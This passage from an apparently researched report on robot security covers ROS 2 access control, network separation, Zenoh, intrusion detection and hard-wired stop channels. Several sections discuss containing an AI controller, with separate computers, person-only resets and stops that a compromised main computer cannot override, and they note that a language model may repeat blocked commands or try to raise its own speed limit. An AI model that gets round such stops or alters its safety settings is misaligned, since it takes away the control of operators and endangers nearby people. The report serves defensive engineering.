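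Feng and colleagues consider controls on individual topics necessary but not sufficient, and recommend adding information-flow control. Picaros would help protect privacy, but it covers only secrecy. Preventing dangerous motion requires integrity labels, which show that a command came from a trustworthy source. A motor controller could then reject any command that had not passed through the safety monitor, even if another program had relayed it. Pandya and colleagues mention that other systems have such labels, but did not build them for ROS 2.

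### Which guarantees have held up

The evidence is strongest for SROS 2's protection against outsiders. None of the three studies forged a certificate or broke the encryption, and Sakib and colleagues' second vehicle could not get in without stolen keys. However, a separate formal analysis found a replay attack on DDS authentication and tested it in OpenDDS, which is not ROS 2's default DDS implementation. The protection also holds only if the owner has switched on strict checking, no ROS 1 bridge provides another way in, and the DDS software can handle a malformed packet from an outsider without crashing.

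ROS 2 permissions are reliable against a program that makes mistakes, such as a language model that publishes on the wrong topic. They become much less reliable if the program can read other programs' keys or create new nodes freely, so they restrict an AI controller less as it gains more general access to the robot's computer.

Revoking access is the weakest part of authentication and access control in ROS 2. Until a robot's DDS product and ROS 2 release both support automatic revocation, an owner who no longer trusts a program should stop it, replace its credentials and restart the nodes that communicate with it.

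SROS 2 does not guarantee that a permitted message will arrive, and it adds a few new ways for delivery to fail. A missing file, an expired certificate or an incomplete policy can make the motor controller reject messages from the operator's tablet, so the tablet's stop button would not work. A regular heartbeat signal from the tablet would reduce this risk, because the robot would stop as soon as it no longer accepted the tablet's messages.

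## Network separation, updates and intrusion detection

SROS 2 controls what programs may do once they can reach a robot's network. Network separation limits which machines can reach that network, so it also helps protect robots that run ROS 1 or have an unpatched DDS flaw. Updates remove known flaws, and intrusion detection looks for attacks that get past the other protections.

### Separating control traffic

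On a single shared network, a visitor's phone can contact a warehouse robot directly. Network separation divides the site into several networks, such as those for robot control, offices, guests and the internet. A firewall between them blocks every connection the owner has not approved. The office computer that assigns tasks could then reach one server on the control network but not the robot, and the visitor's phone could reach neither.

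Mejía, Cervera and Marín (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, tested this approach on a Unitree Go2 Pro. They placed a small computer between the robot and the building's Wi-Fi, with one wireless adapter on the building's network and the other creating a private network for the robot. They also turned on SROS 2 with strict checking, limited DDS discovery to chosen network connections, and ran the software in containers, which keep programs and their files apart.

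The team then tried to interfere with the robot from a computer on the building's Wi-Fi that had no SROS 2 credentials.

| Attempt | What blocked it |
|---|---|
| Finding the robot by scanning the network | Separation |
| Connecting to the robot's address | Separation |
| Listing topics | Separation and SROS 2 |
| Reading protected topics | SROS 2 |
| Sending motion commands | SROS 2 |
| Changing the security files | SROS 2's signatures |

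Every attempt failed, and the robot did not move until an authorised computer sent a command. Separation hid the robot, but it would not have been enough by itself. The small computer in front of the robot belonged to both networks, so its ROS 2 programs were still visible.

Average processor use on the small computer rose from 31% to 40%, and the peak rose from 65% to 89%. The average is manageable, but the peak would leave little processing capacity for a learned controller on the same machine. These figures come from one 15-minute run, though the team reports that repeated runs gave similar results.

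Owners can also limit discovery so that a node searches for others only on its own computer or on listed computers. This prevents two robots in one building from connecting by accident. Giving each robot a separate domain number also prevents this, but the number is not secret, and the outsider's computer in the Go2 test used the robot's number.

Owners should switch off unneeded network services, since a flaw in an unused service is just as dangerous as a flaw in one that is used. Universal Robots gave similar advice to customers who could not immediately install the fix for CVE-2026-8153.

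A virtual private network for remote maintenance keeps strangers out of the connection, but Mejía and colleagues point out that it does not enforce permissions on topics. A technician's infected laptop could therefore do as much harm as a compromised machine in the warehouse. It is safer to end the remote connection at a separate computer that records each session and passes on diagnostic data but not motion commands.

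### When the intruder is already inside

A firewall has to let legitimate commands through, so it cannot stop false ones sent from an authorized machine that has been compromised. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) found that attackers could still take over industrial robots through their control stations. Alias Robotics' Robot Immune System protected the robots it ran on from direct attacks, but two of the robots in the study were still open to takeover through their stations. The study concluded that industrial network guidelines were not enough and that owners also had to secure each robot and ROS itself. The software it tested is now old, but control stations still need permission to command robots.

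Separation also does little to restrict an AI controller that runs on the robot's main computer, because its messages to the motor controller never cross a firewall. To restrict it, the owner would have to put the AI controller on its own computer and let only sensor data, tasks and proposed motions pass between the two. The *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model*, part of the official ROS 2 Design, advises that trusted nodes should not trust untrusted ones, and gives a third-party object tracker as an example of an untrusted node. A learned controller from an outside supplier should also be treated as untrusted.

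A firewall between Wi-Fi networks does not block Bluetooth, which gave attackers a route into several Unitree models. The review *SoK* by Surve and colleagues notes that humanoids work outside secured facilities, where strangers can walk up to them. For example, a robot that moves between a hospital's wards and its public lobby cannot rely on the building to keep strangers away.

### Zenoh as an alternative to DDS

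In Zenoh, the newer alternative to DDS, nodes find each other by connecting to a router rather than advertising themselves to the whole local network, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 middleware implementations*. The router is a program that shares information about each node with the others, and the nodes then exchange data directly. According to the package catalogue ROS Index, multicast discovery is off by default, so nodes cannot find each other without the router.

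This reduces discovery traffic by 97% to 99%, according to Al-Batati, Koubaa and colleagues in *ROS 2 in a Nutshell*. It also gives the owner one place to control connections between computers. But the router accepts connections on all of its computer's networks by default, so it still needs a firewall or access rules.

The Zenoh router resembles the ROS 1 Master, but a crash does less damage. The 2024 ROSCon talk *RMW Zenoh An alternative middleware for ROS 2* explained that existing connections between nodes survive a router crash. A tablet already connected to the warehouse robot could still send a stop request, but one switched on after the crash could not find the robot. The talk also listed missed-deadline events as unsupported at the time, so a developer who relies on the middleware to report a missing heartbeat should test that feature after changing to Zenoh.

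Kilted Kaiju, released in May 2025, was the first ROS 2 version with full support for Zenoh. Full support requires daily tests on the main operating systems and support for authentication, access control and encryption, according to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Kilted Kaiju Release!* Fast DDS remains the default in Lyrical Luth, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Release Lyrical Luth*. Because support for Kilted is ending, Lyrical is the better choice for a new robot that uses Zenoh.

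None of Zenoh's main protections is on by default. *Security*, part of Zenoh's protocol specification, explains that Zenoh doesn't add encryption or signatures to an insecure connection. It relies on a secure connection type such as TLS, the encryption that websites use, and each node enforces its own access rules. ROS Index's *zenoh_security_tools* describes an official tool that converts SROS 2 policies and certificates into Zenoh settings. An owner who moves a protected robot from DDS to Zenoh has to run this tool and test the result. The tool is still maturing. In September 2025, its developers added missing access rules for a type of topic that keeps messages for late subscribers.

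DDS Security can encrypt a message all the way from sender to receiver, while Zenoh encrypts each connection separately, so a router that relays a message decrypts it and encrypts it again. The security company CENSUS built a simulated car network with five routers and showed that an intruder on one router could read the data passing through it (*Zenoh Protocol Security Analysis*). CENSUS sells services to companies that need to fix this weakness, but the specification confirms that protection depends on the individual connection.

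This weakness matters little on a single robot because nodes exchange data directly. But when a remote operator's commands pass through routers, an intruder on one of them could alter or discard a stop request. The sender can sign and encrypt important messages before handing them to Zenoh, but the developer has to build that protection and manage the keys.

Lee and colleagues see an advantage in Zenoh's approach because an owner can encrypt only the traffic that crosses a chosen boundary and avoid encryption delays elsewhere. But messages inside the boundary have no protection from a compromised program there.

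The public record of Zenoh-related flaws is short. NVD's *CVE-2026-32708 Detail* describes a high-severity flaw in the drone autopilot PX4, in which an oversized message could crash the program that connects the autopilot to Zenoh. The flaw was in PX4's code, not in Zenoh, and PX4's developers fixed it in version 1.17.0-rc2. Zenoh has had much less outside testing than DDS, so its short record is weak evidence that it is secure.

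### Updates and why robots miss them

Updates are the only lasting fix for many flaws, but they also give attackers another way in. Surve and colleagues list wireless update channels among the things that expose humanoid robots to attack. Signed firmware reduces this risk because the robot refuses to install any update without the manufacturer's valid signature. The robot should also refuse old versions, because a signed release from two years ago may contain flaws that later releases fixed.

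A manufacturer also has to check its dependencies, the outside software that its own software uses. Deps.rs' automated check, *Crate zenoh*, lists 44 direct dependencies for Zenoh's main package, of which 6 are out of date and 1 is possibly insecure. "Possibly insecure" means that Zenoh's build settings allow a version with a known flaw. A robot with Zenoh may not contain that version, so someone has to check which one it has.

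Robots often stay unpatched because no patch exists, as with ROS 1 after its developers ended support. Only half of the robot-specific flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database had a confirmed fix. When a fix exists, installing it means taking a working robot out of service and testing it again, and an owner may reasonably fear that the update will cause new problems.

A 2025 Zenoh update for the ROS 2 release Jazzy justified that fear. The forum post *Wire Breaking Change in rmw_zenoh for ROS 2 Jazzy* warned that programs using the new version could not communicate with those using an earlier one, and that trying to do so would crash them. Updating a few machines first, normally a sensible precaution, could therefore have caused a failure. If the warehouse owner had updated the tablet but not the robot, the tablet's stop button would not have worked. The developers called the change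 exceptional and promised to avoid such breaks from Kilted onwards.

An owner can test an update on one complete robot, including its tablet and any server it uses, before updating the rest of the fleet. The test should include every way of stopping the robot. Until the update is ready, network separation can reduce the number of machines able to exploit the flaw it fixes.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

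The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, legally requires manufacturers that sell connected products in the EU to do some of this work. It covers most commercial robots, but not products made exclusively for defence or national security. Under its timetable, manufacturers had to start reporting attacks on 11 September 2026, and the main obligations begin on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product once it learns that an attacker is actively exploiting the flaw. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a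 month after the notification.

This duty covers robots already on the market, but it does not require manufacturers to report every flaw. On the public evidence, the February 2026 flaw in the Unitree Go2 would not have triggered it, because CISA knew of a demonstration but no attacks. A manufacturer that keeps no logs may never learn of an attack.

The obligations that begin in 2027 could do more to change how robots work. Manufacturers will have to:

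- assess a product's security risks and sell it without known exploitable flaws;
- make its default settings secure and protect it from unauthorised access;
- keep a list of its main software components and check those that come from others;
- provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

A robot that accepts ROS 2 commands from anyone on its network would be hard to reconcile with the second obligation. The regulation allows exceptions for products tailor-made for a business customer, if both sides agree. Robots sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these obligations unless someone substantially modifies them later, so many existing robots will keep their open defaults.

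The regulation places most of the responsibility on the company that sells the robot, even if the flaw is in open middleware. Volunteers who publish free code outside a business do not have a manufacturer's duties, and organisations that support open software for commercial use have lighter duties.

### What an intrusion detector observes

An intrusion detection system raises an alarm when activity looks like an attack, and an intrusion prevention system also responds to it. On a ROS 2 robot, either system can monitor which nodes are present, which topics they use, how often they send messages and what the messages contain. It can also monitor the operating system for signs of an attack, such as an unexpected program.

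*Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz, 2024) describes a rule-based system. One program records the robot's nodes, topics and messages. Another compares them with rules the developer wrote, sets a threat level and starts a response. On the warehouse robot, a rule might raise an alarm if a second program starts publishing final motion commands, or if a speed command exceeds one metre per second.

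RIPS responds by changing the robot's operating mode. Depending on the threat, it can switch off an arm or bar the robot from an area while other functions continue. In *Towards a robotic intrusion prevention system*, Martín, Soriano-Salvador and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the approach on a real social robot under several kinds of attack and reported that it preserved people's privacy and safety.

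The RIPS prototype observes only messages on topics, not services or actions. On the warehouse robot, it would miss a service request that changed the safety monitor's settings. RIPS also has to read the robot's messages, so on a protected robot it would need credentials for many topics. Those credentials should let it read messages but not send motion commands, because otherwise an intruder who took over the detector could drive the robot.

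The best response depends on what the robot is doing.

| Response | Effect on the warehouse robot | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the operator | None until the operator acts | The robot keeps moving during an attack |
| Lower the speed limit | The robot slows down but keeps working | An intruder may control the program that enforces the limit |
| Switch off the arm | The base can still move away from people | The arm may drop its load or block the aisle |
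| Stop the robot | All motion ends | False alarms halt work, and a legged robot could fall |

Disconnecting suspicious machines is risky if one of them is the operator's tablet, because a false alarm would then disable the tablet's stop button.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, rather than relying on written rules. Boone and Afghah (2025), in *Securing Swarms*, trained a detector on labelled attacks from a network at an industrial water-tank test site, then adapted it to unlabelled ROS 2 data. They tested it on ROSPaCe, a dataset of about 30 million samples that other researchers recorded over four days on a ROS 2 system for monitoring train carriages.

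The detector caught 95% of the attack samples (recall), 89% of its alarms were correct (precision), and its overall accuracy was 88%. These figures look good partly because attacks make up 78% of the dataset, so a detector that flagged everything would be right 78% of the time. The three figures imply that the detector also flagged roughly a third or more of the normal samples, so a robot that stopped at every alarm could hardly work.

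One of the simpler methods in the comparison had a higher accuracy, 94.7%. But its precision was also 94.7% and its recall was 100%, which is possible only if it flagged practically every sample as an attack. A detector that does this is useless, but it can still rank first when methods are compared on accuracy alone.

In the same comparison, three standard methods reached accuracies of 87% to 95% when trained only on normal activity, but 14% to 21% when their training data included attacks. If an owner trains a detector on an already compromised robot, the detector may classify the intrusion as normal.

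Other results vary widely. Boone and Afghah cite a study of simulated message floods in which a detector trained on labelled examples reached 97% accuracy, while one trained without labels reached 64%. Sabouri lists a result of 97.1% detection with 1.8% false alarms on general ROS 2 traffic. Even that false-alarm rate would be troublesome on the warehouse robot because, with one check a second, it would produce a false alarm about every 56 seconds.

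The attacks in these tests also differ from those that matter most for oversight. ROSPaCe contains two kinds of scanning and four kinds of attack that disrupt service, but no false motion commands or sensor readings. In a separate laboratory test by Shen and colleagues, four checks on robot data each missed at least 87% of falsified readings.

A detector would be harder for an intruder on the robot to disable if it ran on a separate device. *RoboShield*, a free tool announced on the ROS forum in July 2026, runs on a small computer on the network and monitors DDS traffic for unknown participants and message floods. It remains a proposal until someone tests it on a working robot. A detector outside the robot also cannot read the contents of encrypted messages.

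A detector that watches several networks would require communication between them, which weakens their separation, as the researchers who conducted the 2020 industrial study noted in the forum thread *Red teaming ROS and ROS-Industrial packages*. A device that only receives copies of the traffic would reduce this risk.

### Ranking the measures by evidence

Field use is the strongest evidence that a security measure is practical, though it does not show how many attacks the measure prevents. Laboratory tests can show that a measure blocks a particular attack, but not how it performs over years of operation.

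| Rank | Measure | Strongest evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network separation | Field use, and a laboratory test with SROS 2 on a real robot | Little protection against a compromised machine inside |
| 2 | Signed updates and patching | Field use | Many robots have no fix to install |
| 3 | Zenoh with security switched on | Official support and routine software tests | Few independent security tests |
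| 4 | Rule-based intrusion prevention | Laboratory tests on a real social robot | The RIPS prototype covers only topics |
| 5 | Learned anomaly detection | Laboratory tests on recorded or simulated data | Too many false alarms to stop a robot automatically |
| 6 | RoboShield | Proposal | Needs testing on a working robot |

Network separation ranks above updates because an owner can set it up without waiting for the manufacturer, and it can keep outsiders from reaching flaws that nobody has found yet. An anomaly detector is more useful for alerting a person to possible attacks and recording them than for deciding when to stop the robot.

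## Stop functions that do not depend on the middleware

A stop that must work after the robot's main software has crashed or an intruder has taken it over cannot rely on that software. Engineers therefore add a separate, much simpler channel. The AI controller, the navigation software and the operator's app can all send motion commands, but this channel must enable motion and can disable it at any time. On the warehouse robot, the channel is the safety controller, which can switch off the drives' torque whatever speed the main computer commands.

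The stop channel has to be simple enough for people to check. An engineer can examine every state of a small program that reads two buttons and a laser scanner, but not every state of a learned model.

### Permission to move

In 2019, members of a ROS safety group debated a version of this idea in the forum thread *Safety-critical WG*. In the proposed design, the motor controller would stop unless it kept receiving both a movement command and a separate "safety go" message. A small program would send the safety go message only while a trusted sensor showed that the robot could move without a collision until that message expired. The member who described the design argued that only the sensor, the small program and the motor controller would need certification, not all of ROS or the operating system.

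Another participant disagreed. If the small program ran as a ROS node, its developers would also have to show that ROS supported it correctly, which is very hard because ROS is so complex. The motor controller could also fail or mistake garbled data for permission. The participant thought the design would be easy to certify on a small processor without ROS or an operating system.

The objection is a good one, because stopping when messages cease protects only against missing messages, not against a false permission signal. A permission signal sent through ROS needs the same protection as every other ROS message, unlike one sent over its own wire.

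### Duplicate channels and one-way status

Like the torque signal to the drives, the inputs that trigger a stop usually come in pairs, so that one fault cannot disable the stop. Universal Robots' *Safety I/O* requires installers to keep the two inputs in each pair on separate branches. If they shared a wire, one short circuit could disable both.

MiR's *Safeguarded stop interface* describes a mobile robot that operates only while two inputs both receive 24 volts and goes into a protective stop if either drops to zero. If the inputs differ for more than three seconds, the safety controller registers an error and someone has to restart the robot. Without this comparison, one input could stay stuck for months without anyone noticing until the other also failed.

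Industrial robots no longer have to use two channels. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, their main safety standard, required two by default. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a committee member from the chipmaker Analog Devices explains that the 2025 edition dropped this rule and that the committee agreed instead on a figure of 4.43E-7 dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours. A single channel that tests itself well can achieve that. The committee member argues that design errors are a bigger worry than random faults in complex electronics. Two channels running the same faulty program will make the same mistake, and if they share a password, an intruder can change both almost as easily as one.

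The signal that reports a hardware stop to ROS should be one-way. The safety controller can switch an electrical output that the main computer reads but cannot use to send commands back.

A useful status report also shows whether a stop function is switched off or is on but has not acted. The OPC Foundation's *ProtectiveStopFunctionType ObjectType Definition*, part of a standard for industrial data exchange, has separate variables for whether the function is enabled and whether it has acted. In its example, opening a guard door stops the machine in automatic mode but not in manual mode, because the door's stop function is disabled in manual mode. An operator who saw only "no stop active" could wrongly assume that opening the door would still stop the machine.

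Status data from the safety controller can also expose a false display. The safety-rated network interface on Universal Robots arms reports a robot as moving if any joint turns at 0.02 radians per second (about one degree per second) or faster. If the warehouse operator had a panel fed by the safety controller, an intruder on the main computer could not make a moving robot look stationary just by changing the tablet's display.

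### A restart that needs a person

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit a restart. On one of RobCo's robot arms, someone has to release the emergency stop and then press a reset button, according to RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*.

The reset matters more with an AI controller because language models sometimes repeat a blocked command unchanged. If the model could also send the reset, its next attempt might undo the stop. A physical reset button wired to the safety controller leaves the decision to reset with a person. The button should be somewhere with a clear view of the robot.

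Protective stops are often less strict about restarting. The MiR robot can leave its protective stop once both inputs receive 24 volts again, without a button press. The regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself if this creates no hazard, and a warehouse robot would get little work done if someone had to reset it each time a person walked past. The drawback is that the robot then relies on its sensor to detect that the person has left. A sensible compromise is to resume automatically after a brief interruption of the scanner's field, but to require a reset after an emergency stop or a disagreement between channels.

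The regulation also allows a remote supervisor to restart an autonomous mobile machine, but only if they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Indirect viewing presumably includes a camera, in which case the decision depends on an accurate image. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, which is much less than most robot apps allow.

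### Wireless stops and the heartbeat

A mobile robot in a warehouse can't be wired to a remote stop button, so the button needs a wireless link. If the button only sends a message when someone presses it, and the radio link has failed, the message never arrives and the robot keeps moving.

If the remote instead sends a regular heartbeat, the robot stops when the signal ceases. A flat battery, a broken remote or a jammed radio would each stop the robot. Interference can halt the robot but cannot keep it moving against the operator's wishes, because that would take heartbeats that the robot accepts. The robot must therefore authenticate each heartbeat and check that it is new, usually with a counter or a time stamp, so that it rejects recordings of old signals.

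An open design called Protective Stop works this way. Its entry in the Open Source Hardware Association's register (OSHWA, *Protective Stop*, 2026) is dated 27 August and covers version 1.2. The remote reads a physical switch through two channels, one on each core of its processor, and sends the switch's state 10 times a second through an encrypted tunnel. A program on the machine starts a controlled stop if it receives a stop request or the signals stop arriving. According to the entry, every failure ends in "no message", which stops the machine. Encrypted tunnels normally also authenticate both ends, which matters more here than secrecy because an eavesdropper would learn little from the switch's state.

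A person starts this stop, despite its name, which refers to the controlled way the robot comes to rest. The README for an earlier version, Polymath Robotics' *Polymath Protective Stop*, warns that it is not an emergency stop and that nobody should use it when people are in immediate danger. In that version, the robot also sends heartbeats back so the remote can detect whether the robot is still receiving its signals. Owners can switch off remote monitoring when someone on site has a physical emergency stop, but they should restrict who can change that setting.

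The receiving end deserves the most scrutiny. If the design's ROS 2 node for the machine ran on the robot's main computer, the stop function would have the same weaknesses as an app's stop button, however well the tunnel protects the radio link. An installer can avoid them by running the receiver on a separate small computer that switches an input on the safety controller.

### Whether Protective Stop has a safety certificate

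OSHWA's certificate confirms that a hardware design is open for others to study and build, but it does not measure how reliably the hardware stops a robot.

In a September 2026 forum post, *Open Source Safety Consortium*, one of the project's founders called the design a prototype that was "not certified (yet!)" and needed careful testing before production use. Polymath Robotics, a founding member of the consortium, already uses it. The consortium is aiming for the rigour of safety integrity level (SIL) 3 and performance level e. SILs range from 1 to 4, and for a function in constant use, SIL 3 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

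Along with the design, the consortium publishes a draft safety case that includes hazards, tests, assumptions and known gaps, so that other developers do not have to start from nothing. Reusing the safety case would not be enough to get a whole machine approved. The founder gives the example of a haul truck, which would still need its own braking analysis and tests at the mine.

Certified wireless stops are available commercially. AgriTechTomorrow's *FORT Robotics Launches Wireless E-Stop Pro* (2026) reports that an outside assessor certified the product to SIL 3 under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The product has a range of 200 metres. An owner who needs a wireless stop to protect people today should buy a certified one, because SIL 3 is still only a target for the open design. Anyone can look for mistakes in the open design, which may eventually make it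 easier to trust than a closed product.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

The heartbeat timeout is how long the robot waits without a valid signal before it brakes. If the robot travels at speed *v*, waits for a time *t* and then slows at a constant rate *a*, its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The *vt* part is the distance covered at full speed before braking, and *v*²/(2*a*) is the distance covered while braking. A warehouse robot in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026) normally drives at 1.5 to 2.0 metres per second. At 1.5 metres per second, decelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 2.25/4, or about 0.56 metres, while braking. A timeout of 0.3 seconds adds 0.45 metres, and a timeout of one second adds 1.5 metres.

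| Delay before braking | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Distance at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s, when the next heartbeat delivers a stop request | 0.7 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.3 s timeout | 1.0 m | 1.6 m |
| 1 s timeout | 2.1 m | 3.0 m |

The timeout the owner chooses affects the stopping distance only if the radio link fails. When the link works, the stop request arrives with the next heartbeat, and the robot stops in about 0.7 metres. The distances exclude the operator's reaction time and any delay in the brakes.

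With a short timeout, ordinary interference halts the robot more often. At 10 heartbeats a second, a 0.3-second timeout runs out after about three missing signals in a row, and a one-second timeout after about ten. If the radio loses 5% of signals at random, the chance that any three in a row go missing is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. The remote sends 36,000 signals an hour, so with the shorter timeout the robot would stop without cause about four times an hour. If the radio lost only 1%, this would happen about once every 28 hours. With the longer timeout, random losses at either rate would practically never stop the robot.

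Real losses are seldom random, though. A forklift or metal shelf may block the signal for half a second at a time, which would trip the shorter timeout but not the longer one. Owners therefore need to measure the radio link along the robot's actual route before choosing a timeout.

They can also lower the speed. With a one-second timeout, the warehouse robot would stop within one metre if it drove at about 0.83 metres per second. In a corner with bad reception, driving slowly may be better than halting every few minutes.

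### When stopping is not simply safe

A wheeled robot that loses power on a level floor brakes or rolls to a halt and stays there, but not every robot has such a simple safe state. One objection in the 2019 ROS discussion was that developers can't assume stopping is always the right action, and have to work out how their own robot needs to stop.

The danger of stopping a robot by cutting its power is clearest in legged robots. Sabouri notes that a four-legged robot has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and that recovering from a failure takes active balancing and several steps. A communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step on stairs. A 50-kilogram robot moving at three metres per second carries 225 joules of kinetic energy, so cutting its power in mid-stride could make it fall into the person the stop was supposed to protect.

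For such a robot, a lost heartbeat should usually start a controlled movement, such as slowing and lowering the body to the ground before the power is switched off. This brings back some of the dependence that the separate channel was supposed to remove, because the safety controller can cut torque by itself but needs working balance software to lower the body. A designer can have the safety controller request the movement and cut the power after a fixed time, whether or not the movement has finished. If an intruder controls the balance software, the robot may then fall, and the remaining protection is to keep people further away than it can fall or slide.

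A surgical robot may instead need to hold an instrument still when it stops, or let the surgeon withdraw it, because a sudden release or jerk could injure the patient. Robots that carry loads also need a controlled stop. If the warehouse robot's gripper opened when an emergency stop cut the power, a box could fall on someone's foot. A gripper that stays closed without power avoids this.

The Machinery Regulation allows for these cases. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. The machine must not drop or eject anything it is holding. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk.

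There is less agreement on how to apply such principles to robots that balance. Novanta, which makes robot components, takes part in an ISO working group on what it calls dynamically stable industrial mobile robots. Its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work on the standard began in July 2025 and describes experts debating the wording of a draft. Manufacturers are selling humanoids in the meantime. Agility Robotics makes the two-legged Digit for factories and warehouses. Its *Built for the Real World* says the company's third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop to provide functional safety. The company later added more safety measures.

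### What ISO 10218 and IEC 62443 require

Safety standards used to include little about deliberate interference. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the third edition of ISO 10218-1, adds cybersecurity requirements "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". It also has clauses on restart and reset, limiting stopping distance, and setting the parameters of safety functions.

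According to the Analog Devices engineer in ELE Times, manufacturers now have to assess cyber risks. The standard refers them to a technical specification, IEC TS 63074, which in turn refers to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. The engineer would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443 but considered the result good. The new edition also covers safety data sent over a network, which the old one did not. It mostly follows the "black channel" approach, which treats the network as unreliable and has the devices at each end check every message.

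Under IEC 62443, the owner or integrator divides a site into zones by risk and controls the connections between them. The part on risk assessment calls for separating safety equipment from everything else, physically or logically. If that is impossible, the whole zone counts as safety-related. If the warehouse robot's safety controller were on the same open network as the AI controller, the AI controller's computer would fall within the safety zone, which would mean extra work. The series also warns against security measures that obstruct essential functions, so nobody should have to enter a password to stop a robot.

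These standards leave out many of the robots with published flaws. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes military, medical and consumer robots from ISO 10218-1, along with service robots that the public can approach. ISO 10218-2 covers installing a robot at a workplace but not the mobility of an arm mounted on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025). The warehouse robot's driving therefore has to meet a different standard from its arm. Further guidance on using ISO 10218-2 was still a committee draft in 2026 (ISO, *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems*, 2026).

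### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, is law, and it replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its requirements come close to the design principle in this section:

- Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would lead to a hazard.
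- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and stop controls have priority over start controls.
- Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard.
- The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of changes to its software.
- A remote-controlled mobile machine must respond only to its intended control units, and must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

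The last requirement makes a heartbeat compulsory for remote-controlled mobile machines. An autonomous machine must perform its safety functions itself, even while a remote supervisor is giving it orders. The regulation also prohibits the machine and its operators from changing safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. An AI controller that could raise its own speed limit would break this rule.

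Manufacturers have complained that they lack time and clear instructions. In January 2026, CECIMO's industry paper *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* raised the concern that companies and authorities might interpret some requirements differently. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, industry representatives wanted the cybersecurity provisions to start on 11 December 2027, together with the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. One reason was that EN 50742, the European standard meant to show manufacturers how to protect machines against corruption, was late. It was still a final draft awaiting approval in 2026. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* lists three parts of IEC 62443 as related standards.

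Cybersecurity is still among the Machinery Regulation requirements that apply from 20 January 2027, according to the notice for *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, an autumn 2026 webinar from the Swedish research institute RISE. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. Until then, a vision system that detects people in a robot's path has to meet the general safety requirements but not the detailed AI ones.

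### How strong the evidence for independence is

The best reason to trust an independent stop is that it relies on a physical signal. If the drives produce torque only while two wires carry that signal, no message on the robot's network can replace it. Calculated failure rates and long industrial use also support trusting such a stop when faults are ordinary.

There is less evidence about attacks, and most of it comes from manufacturers. MiR's Wi-Fi password flaw did not affect the emergency stop, as expected for a stop on a separate channel. But the default safety-controller password on older MiR robots and IOActive's 2017 demonstration on a Universal Robots arm showed that intruders can sometimes access the settings of a safety function even when it is separate.

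The 2026 takeover flaw in Universal Robots' PolyScope 5 leaves open whether an intruder could get from the main computer to the safety controller. Neither the manufacturer's advisory nor *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), a commentary from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, addresses this question. The commentary argues that a safely designed collaborative robot is "only as safe as the environment in which it operates". This is fair for any function whose settings someone can change over the network, but too sweeping for a hard-wired stop. To test the stop directly, researchers could take over the main computer, press the stop button while their software commanded full speed, and measure how far the robot travelled. They could then try to change the safety settings.

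Until such tests are common, owners should look for connections that people add for convenience, such as a shared service password or a status link that also accepts commands. Universal Robots protects its safety network settings with a password entered on the robot's screen. That prevents casual changes, but people share passwords and forget to replace default ones. A key switch on the safety controller is harder to bypass remotely because someone has to be there to turn it.

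Owners can check part of this themselves, following the manufacturer's test procedure. With the area clear and the robot moving slowly, they can press the emergency stop while the software is still commanding motion, then release it and confirm that the robot stays still until someone presses reset. This test would not reveal a shortened scanner range or a raised speed limit. To find those, owners have to compare the safety controller's current settings with a copy kept off the robot.
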